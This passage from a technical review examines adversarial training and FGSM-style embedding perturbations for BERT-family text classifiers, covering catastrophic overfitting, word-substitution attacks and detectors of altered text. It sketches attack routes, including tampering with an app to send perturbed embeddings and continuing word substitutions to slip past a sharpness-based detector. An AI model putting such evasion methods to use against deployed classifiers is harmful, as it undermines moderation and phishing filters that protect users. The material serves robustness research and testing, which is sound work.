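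Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. It can set in within a single epoch. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it occurred in a CIFAR-10 model around epoch 13, when accuracy suddenly dropped under ten-step PGD and jumped under FGSM. The same paper also reports the failure with a different single-step attack, so replacing the gradient's sign with another direction does not guarantee that training will avoid it.

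*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller and does not prevent catastrophic overfitting, contrary to what Wong and colleagues had concluded. The lengths in the table are consistent with this finding, since both models trained on full-length perturbations failed, including one with a random start. The paper attributes the failure to a loss that becomes highly nonlinear close to the input. Its remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients within the allowed region point in different directions.

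Other image methods reuse earlier perturbations, much as FAT does. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes one, FGSM-MEP, which starts from the perturbations of previous epochs to avoid the collapse. Wong and colleagues' simpler recipe is still used on text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) applies it to a detector's internal features for a text, with a random start and a step of 1.25ε. It sets ε to 25% of the average feature size, separately for two groups of features that may differ in scale.

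Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy under PGD on the embeddings after each epoch, so they can't rule out a partial collapse. A complete collapse seems unlikely because their models did well against attacks not used in training.

### The collapse on toxic comments

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports results that resemble catastrophic overfitting in BERT and RoBERTa. Both models were trained for ten epochs with FGM at ε = 1.0. The name FGM usually refers to an L2 step. The Jigsaw dataset contains comments written by people, and the ToxiGen dataset contains machine-generated statements about minority groups. The table gives accuracy on adversarial texts.

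| Epoch | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 69.0% | 31.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 12.4% | 34.0% | 25.1% |
| 3 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 23–32% | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 23–32% | 33.6% | 37.3% |

On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 42.7% to 10.9% between epochs 3 and 4, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% to 12.4% right after epoch 1. Accuracy on unaltered comments stayed between 93% and 95% throughout. Accuracy under attack did not collapse on ToxiGen.

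It is less clear what these figures measure. The model scores 0.00% on the Jigsaw texts before adversarial training, as expected if those texts had already fooled it. If so, the table shows how each retrained model handles a fixed set of old attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, a new PGD attack on the current model succeeds while the single-step attack fails. The paper doesn't report either attack's success rate by epoch.

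The class imbalance in the Jigsaw texts is another problem. The attack ran on 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and succeeded on 5,026. At least 4,443 of those, or 88%, must therefore be harmless comments that BERT misclassified as toxic after the attack. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would score at least 88% on the adversarial texts and about 92% on the unaltered ones. A swing of 30 points could therefore come from a change in how often the model labels comments toxic, with no change in its sensitivity to small perturbations. Reporting results separately for toxic and harmless comments would show which explanation is right.

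The paper's own explanation concerns attention heads, parallel units that each mix information between positions differently. Each layer of BERT-base has twelve. Switching off one head in BERT's tenth layer raised accuracy on the Jigsaw adversarial texts by 50.5 points, and switching off one in RoBERTa's seventh layer raised it by 70.4. On ToxiGen, no single head had nearly as much effect. The paper argues that on Jigsaw, gradients through the dominant head determine the perturbations, so training makes the model rely on that head even more until it becomes brittle.

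This explanation is plausible, but the measurements come from the models before adversarial training, and nobody tracked the heads across epochs to see whether the reliance grew before the collapse. The size of the perturbation could instead explain the collapse. If FGM here means an L2 step on each text, ε = 1.0 is five times the value that worked best for Yang and colleagues. A rerun on Jigsaw at ε = 0.2 would help distinguish the two explanations.

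The paper's main results for adversarial training, 42.7% and 69.0%, come from the best epoch. That epoch seems to have been chosen using the same adversarial texts, so the scores are probably too high. On a separate test set, the score could easily have already dropped by that epoch.

### Small gains on hate speech and phishing

Hoque and colleagues trained with actual sign steps, and their results include models trained with and without them. The table gives micro F1 on 10,200 test comments. Micro F1 equals accuracy when each comment gets exactly one label. All the models used K-fold cross-validation, which trains several copies on different portions of the data.

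| Task and model | Without sign steps | With sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hate, BanglaBERT | 72.05% | 72.17% |
| Type of hate, MuRIL | 71.88% | 71.90% |
| Target of hate, BanglaBERT | 71.85% | 72.25% |
| Target of hate, MuRIL | 73.44% | 72.92% |
| Target of hate, XLM-R | 68.07% | 73.28% |

Four of the five differences are around half a point or less, and one of those four is a loss. The fifth, a large gain for XLM-R, is questionable because the same model scored 71.23% without cross-validation. Something probably went wrong in the run that scored 68.07%, and the sign steps may have recovered some of the lost points.

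It's somewhat surprising that the sign steps did so little harm. At ε = 0.1 they are probably longer than the embeddings they perturb, so the perturbed texts can't have kept much of their meaning. The clean half of the loss and the unperturbed epochs in between presumably limited the harm. Hoque and colleagues say the perturbations made their model more resilient to typos and informal language, but they did not test the model on altered comments.

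Sajad U P compared four versions of DistilBERT on test emails in which he had deleted, inserted or replaced a growing share of the characters.

| Training | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| L2 steps on the embeddings | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Character noise | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

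Training on perturbed embeddings helped a little, but far less than training on noisy text. Even the accuracy gain from 54.5% to 60.5% with L2 steps may not reflect better detection, because about 60.7% of the emails in the dataset are legitimate and a detector that let everything through would do as well. The gain of 3.6 points at 10% noise is more convincing, although it comes from a single training run with a very small ε.

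The advantage of character noise makes sense, because a typo that changes the tokens moves the input much further than a small perturbation does. The comparison favours character noise, since the test used the same kinds of edits as the character-noise training. But anyone who expects typos can easily generate them for training, and has little reason to rely on perturbed embeddings instead.

### When to use it and what to monitor

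Training on perturbed embeddings is best supported as a regulariser that improves ordinary accuracy, especially on small datasets. FreeLB's larger gains were on RTE and CoLA, and it gained little on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples. On small datasets with noisy test text, Cohen and colleagues found that adversarial training helped more when they fine-tuned only a small set of weights than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

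FAT is a reasonable defence against word substitutions when the attacker's synonyms are unknown and training can run for many epochs. It can also be combined with other defences. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies PGD on the embeddings and training on gradient-guided token swaps, inserted content and paraphrases, both separately and in combination. Adding paraphrases to FAT is sensible because FAT performed poorly against MAYA.

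A trainer can catch most of the problems above with a few routine measurements:

1. Fine-tune a control model for the same number of epochs without perturbations, and another with random perturbations of the same length. Use several seeds for each.
2. After every epoch, measure accuracy on about 200 held-out texts with no attack, with the single step used in training and with ten-step PGD at the same ε. If single-step accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls, go back to the last good checkpoint and use a smaller ε or more steps.
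3. Track the average length of the token embeddings, since growth weakens a fixed ε.
4. Attack the final model afresh with word substitutions, at several softmax temperatures. Texts that fooled an earlier model are no substitute, because the new model may have different weaknesses.
5. Report accuracy separately for each class, and choose the checkpoint on different texts from those in the final results.

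The PGD check takes 2,000 backward passes per epoch. An epoch of single-step training on IMDB takes 50,000, so the check adds about 4% to the training compute.

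## What the test says about robustness to real text

Most of the evidence suggests that FGSM is a poor measure of how easily real words fool a classifier. Training on perturbed embeddings can make a classifier harder to fool with real words, but this does not show that FGSM measures that weakness well.

### Who could carry out the attack

A person typing into a website can choose which rows of the embedding table the model looks up, but can't change the values in those rows. This is why Miyato and colleagues described their training method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

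An attacker could download the same RoBERTa classifier that a company uses and compute its gradients, but couldn't submit perturbed embeddings to the company's copy, which would accept only text. The gradients would still help the attacker choose words, as in HotFlip or GBDA.

Someone who controls the running program can add any vector to the embeddings, but they can also change the predicted label directly, so they have little need for FGSM.

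The attack makes more sense against a system that accepts embeddings from outside. Suppose an app looks up the embeddings on the user's phone and sends them to a server, which runs the rest of the model. A user could alter the app to add a sign step to the embeddings before sending them. The server could block this by accepting only token IDs, or by rejecting any vector that doesn't match a row of its embedding table. Neither defence works if the system has to accept vectors that match no token, such as prompts trained as continuous vectors by another program.

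Even in that system, accuracy at a small ε would overstate security. Nobody reads the vectors, so the attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation small unless the server checks its size.

### Is an embedding attacker stronger than a text attacker?

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one because it can change embeddings in ways that edits to the text cannot. If they were right, a model that withstood every embedding perturbation would also withstand every change of wording, and it would hardly matter who can submit vectors.

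The claim is true if the set of inputs the embedding attacker may use, R, contains every input the text attacker may use, T. The highest loss in R is then at least as high as the highest loss in T. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) prove a version of this in *The King is Naked*. If a model keeps its prediction throughout a ball of radius ε around a text, it also keeps it for every word substitution whose embeddings lie inside that ball. Keeping the prediction for those substitutions does not generally guarantee that the model keeps it throughout the ball.

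Zhu and colleagues keep the perturbation small to preserve the text's meaning, but a small ball around the original embeddings may contain no word substitutions. In that case, the proof covers no real text except the original, whose label was already known.

A rough calculation for BERT-base shows how large the ball would have to be. After subtracting their common component, token embeddings have an average length of about 1.18. Suppose a word and its synonym both have this length and a cosine similarity of 0.6. They are then about 1.05 apart in the L2 norm. The largest limit that Zhu and colleagues used for a whole text was 0.6, which would admit a single substitution only if the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. (Their settings were for RoBERTa, whose embeddings may be longer or shorter.)

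Replacing several words moves the input even farther, because the squared lengths of the substitutions add up. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lets attackers change up to 30% of the words in a news item. The items average 44 words, so that is about 13 substitutions. If each has length 1.05, their combined length is about 3.8.

With an L∞ limit, the number of substitutions doesn't matter, but one large coordinate can put a word outside the limit. A difference of length 1.05 spread over 768 coordinates has coordinates with a typical size of 0.038. If they follow a normal distribution, the largest is about 0.12, so ε must be at least 0.12 to include the synonym. A sign step of that size has length 3.3 at each token, about three times the distance to the synonym and more than twice the length of an average embedding. A model could misclassify text after a step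 that large and still classify it correctly after any synonym substitution.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) criticise L2 balls because they can leave out real substitutes while including a lot of unnecessary space. They instead use the convex hull of a word's allowed substitutes, which consists of all weighted averages of the substitutes' embeddings. They trained LSTM classifiers on film reviews using different regions, then attacked the classifiers with a genetic algorithm that substitutes words.

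| Region used in training | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0% |
| L2 ball | 20.1% |
| Smallest box containing the substitutes | 64.7% |
| Convex hull of the substitutes | 79.0% |

The box and the hull have an advantage because, unlike the L2 ball, they require a list of substitutes in advance. Even so, the gap between 20.1% and 79.0% makes it hard to believe that an attacker confined to a small ball is stronger than one who substitutes words.

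On BERT, Li and colleagues found that FreeLB protected better against word substitutions when they allowed larger perturbations. Under TextFooler on AG News, their version beat the previous best defence by 13.6 points. These results are consistent with the original perturbation region being too small to cover the substitutions. But they enlarged the region by taking more gradient steps, so some of the gain could come from finding more damaging perturbations.

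A text attacker can also make changes that no ball around the original embeddings covers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give the example of a model that is robust around "the movie was good". If the ball is large enough, that robustness extends to "the film was nice", but it can't extend to "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different number of words. Insertions, deletions and many typos also change the number of tokens. So in practice neither the text attacker nor the embedding attacker is strictly stronger, since each can produce inputs that the other cannot.

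There is one more gap, even when the region does contain the substitutions: one of them could succeed where the sign step failed.

### When an embedding result does cover real words

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) closed this gap for some small models in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. They computed a guaranteed lower bound on a text's robust radius, which they call the maximal safe radius, and compared it with the diameter of the embedding space, the largest distance that a substitution could cover. For a convolutional network on some film reviews, the lower bound was larger than the diameter, so no replacement of a single word could change those predictions.

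A successful word substitution gives an upper bound on the radius, so a classifier that is vulnerable to word substitution is also vulnerable to embedding perturbations of some size. But a flip at ε = 0.003 does not imply that a successful word substitution exists.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied the same problem for classifiers that take one vector per sentence. They call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are meant to represent the "embedding gap". Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Shrinking the ball-shaped regions made them easier to verify but less likely to contain new sentences with the same meaning.

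Boxes drawn around a sentence and altered versions of it, then rotated to fit more tightly, were easier to verify and more likely to contain unseen variants. The improvement came partly from a better choice of size and partly from the shape. A tester working with BERT could similarly measure sensitivity towards the embeddings of real substitutes rather than equally in all coordinates.

Including real sentences creates a new problem because some of them may deserve a different label. Casadio and colleagues wanted a classifier to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. They used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it produced a question about enjoying conversation that no longer asks about identity. A classifier guaranteed to give both sentences the same label would therefore get one of them wrong.

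### Adding a human label to the definition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, a method for making BERT and RoBERTa more robust, include the human label in their definition of an adversarial text. Let F be the classifier, o the judgement of a human reader, and tᵢ the embedding of the i-th word. A text x′ is an adversarial version of x when

F(x) = o(x) = o(x′), but F(x′) ≠ o(x′)

and

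‖tᵢ − tᵢ′‖₂ ≤ ε for every word i.

A human gives the original and altered texts the same label, but the classifier gets only the original right. The distance limit applies to each word separately, so each word can change as much in a long text as in a short one.

FGSM can satisfy the distance limit, but nobody can check whether it satisfies the condition on the human label, because a person can't read a list of 768-number vectors and judge whether it is still a negative review. Testers usually assume that a small ε leaves the correct label unchanged, which is reasonable for a perturbation 1% as long as the embedding.

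Wang, Wang and colleagues justify the definition's distance limit by noting that most word-level attacks limit how far a word may move in an embedding space, but that space is often not the classifier's own. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the allowed substitutes are a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, subject to a distance limit, while the classifier uses different vectors. Two words can be close in one space and far apart in the other, so the attack's distance limit can't simply serve as ε for BERT.

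Words that are close together in either space do not reliably share a meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the candidates that several methods produce for the word "sets". Those from the counter-fitted vectors include "defines" and "establishes", but also "toys" and "gambling". BERT's predictions for the position include "google" and "facebook".

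Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, found that attacks replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. The names have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, but the substitution makes the news item false.

Word-substitution results are open to doubt too. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four such attacks on BERT, using human judgements of individual substitutions and a probabilistic analysis. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

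This is a stricter standard than keeping the human label. Replacing Melbourne with Sydney changes the meaning of a sports report but not its topic, so a classifier that moves it to "business" has made a mistake. The figure therefore doesn't show that 96% of the attacks fail under InfoBERT's definition. It does mean that anyone comparing FGSM with word substitution should first have people relabel the altered texts, because word substitution is an unreliable measure without that check.

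### Does embedding sensitivity predict vulnerability to words?

A model's flip thresholds could still be useful without a guarantee if they predicted how often word substitutions succeed. Direct evidence that they do seems scarce. None of the works discussed here correlates flip thresholds with substitution success, either across models or across texts within one model.

In the Fast Adversarial Training experiments, TextFooler fooled ordinarily trained RoBERTa more often than it fooled ordinarily trained BERT on film reviews. We can't tell whether FGSM would have ranked them the same way, because there are no matching flip thresholds for those models.

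Any such comparison also depends on which word attack is used. Singh and colleagues attacked one BERT classifier of film reviews with three methods, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 59.8%, 36.5% or 19.5%, depending on the method. The most damaging method, their own genetic algorithm, changed about 21% of the words, while the others changed 12% to 14%.

Training experiments provide indirect evidence about whether robustness to embedding perturbations carries over to real text. If sensitivity to small perturbations were the main cause of vulnerability to word substitutions, training against such perturbations should remove most of that vulnerability. Li and colleagues found that PGD training on BERT's embeddings raised accuracy from 19.1% to 24.8% under TextFooler and from 27.2% to 39.4% under BERT-Attack. Fast Adversarial Training gave much larger gains, although over many more epochs.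 The two kinds of robustness are probably related, but these results don't let a tester calculate one from the other.

#### Detecting altered text

*Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses embedding sensitivity to detect texts that have already been altered. Its detector takes several sign steps on the input embeddings and measures how much the loss for the predicted label rises. A large rise suggests an altered text. The table gives the chance, in percent, that the detector ranks a random altered text above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50. PWWS is another word-substitution attack, and TextFooler-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on meaning and grammar.

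| Dataset and model | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 91.7 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 90.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 77.5 |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.5 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 88.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 78.4 |
| AG News, BERT | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 72.8 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 90.4 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 76.4 |

These results are strong for both models, and they show that sign steps on embeddings provide information about text that a word attack has already altered. Zheng and colleagues explain that attackers usually stop as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves the altered text just past the decision boundary, where a small change to the embeddings changes the prediction again. The results don't show that ordinary texts with low flip thresholds are the ones on which word attacks can succeed.

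If this explanation is right, an attacker could also evade the detector by continuing to substitute words after the prediction first changes, until the text is far enough from the boundary to look ordinary. The detector does worst on most of the TextFooler-adj texts, which are the most likely to keep their meaning.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) detects altered text by masking important words one at a time and measuring how far each mask moves the average of the model's final-layer vectors. Across RoBERTa, DeBERTa, three datasets and three attacks, the movement was on average 1.89 times as large for altered texts as for ordinary ones. Masking words at random gave nearly the same ratio, 1.88, so the whole altered text seems less stable, not only the words the attacker changed.

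GPS measures a reaction to deleting words, so it isn't evidence about small changes to the input embeddings. Its reported correlation of about 0.65, for BERT-Attack, is between how well a method ranks the altered words and how accurately the detector works. That doesn't show whether more sensitive texts are easier to attack successfully.

One part of GPS does use the gradient at the input embeddings. Tuck and Verma rank words by the length of this gradient at each word. On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the top 20 words in this ranking included more than 80% of the altered ones. InfoBERT relies on a similar assumption for text that hasn't been attacked, treating the words with the largest gradients as the most vulnerable to substitution. The Yelp result makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't test it, because the gradients come from texts the attacker had already changed.

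Tuck and Verma also tested how well the sign-step detector of Zheng and colleagues transfers to other datasets and models. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 0.913 on Yelp reviews to 0.755 when they moved it to IMDB. Moving it from RoBERTa to DeBERTa lowered the score from 0.835 to 0.758. A level of sensitivity that is suspicious for one model or dataset may be normal for another, which is a good reason not to use the same flip threshold for all of them.

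### Three causes of a low flip threshold

A low flip threshold can have causes that matter very differently for real text. Let m be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient with respect to the embeddings. As in the worked example with the weighted sum, but only approximately for BERT, the flip threshold is

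ε* ≈ m / S

The threshold ε* is low if the margin is small or the function is steep. The function can be steep simply because the embeddings are small, since the same relative change is then a smaller absolute change. Dividing ε* by c, the typical size of an embedding coordinate, distinguishes this case from the others. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Margin m | Slope S | Coordinate size c | ε* | ε*/c |
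|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 40% |
| Small margin | 1 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 8% |
| Steep function | 5 | 1,250 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 8% |
| Small embeddings | 5 | 1,250 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 40% |

A small margin matters most for real text. If the classifier scores the right label only slightly above another, many kinds of change could flip the prediction, including a synonym or a typo. But a tester can measure the margin with one ordinary forward pass, without FGSM.

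For real text, a function's steepness matters only in directions that lead to other words. HotFlip's score, computed from the margin's gradient, estimates the effect of each replacement. If the differences between embeddings pointed in random directions, a typical substitution would have about 1/22 of the effect of a sign step of the same length at that token, and the best of 50 substitutes would have about a tenth of the sign step's effect. The differences between real embeddings aren't random, so the tester should compute the score for actual synonyms.

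Small embeddings have no bearing on real text. Rescaling the whole input layer changes every flip threshold and no prediction. (Multiplying all the output scores by a constant has the opposite effect: it changes m and S together but leaves ε* alone. Margins are therefore comparable between texts on one model, but not between models.)

A tester can find out whether FGSM adds anything to the margin for a particular classifier:

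1. Take 500 correctly classified texts and record each one's margin and flip threshold.
2. Attack the same texts with word substitutions, have people relabel the successful ones, and record what share of the words had to change.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between flip threshold and that share. With 500 texts, a correlation above about 0.09 is unlikely to be chance.
4. Repeat the comparison among texts with similar margins. If the correlation disappears, the margin alone would have predicted the result.

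Running the same experiment across models requires many more models than most studies include. With five models, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

### What a tester may claim

An FGSM test on its own supports claims like these:

- "At ε = 0.0025, a sign step on the token embeddings changed 24% of the correct predictions."
- "The L∞ robust radius of each of those texts is below 0.0025."
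- "Model A kept more of its predictions than model B at the same relative perturbation size", provided that PGD gives the same ranking.

It does not support these:

- "An attacker could change 24% of the predictions by rewording the text." The perturbed vectors correspond to no text.
- "The model resists synonyms because it survived FGSM." The region may contain no synonyms, and one step doesn't search all of it.
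- "The perturbation preserves the meaning." No reader can judge a vector.
- "Model A is safer than model B for public use." That needs attacks that change the text, with people checking the labels.
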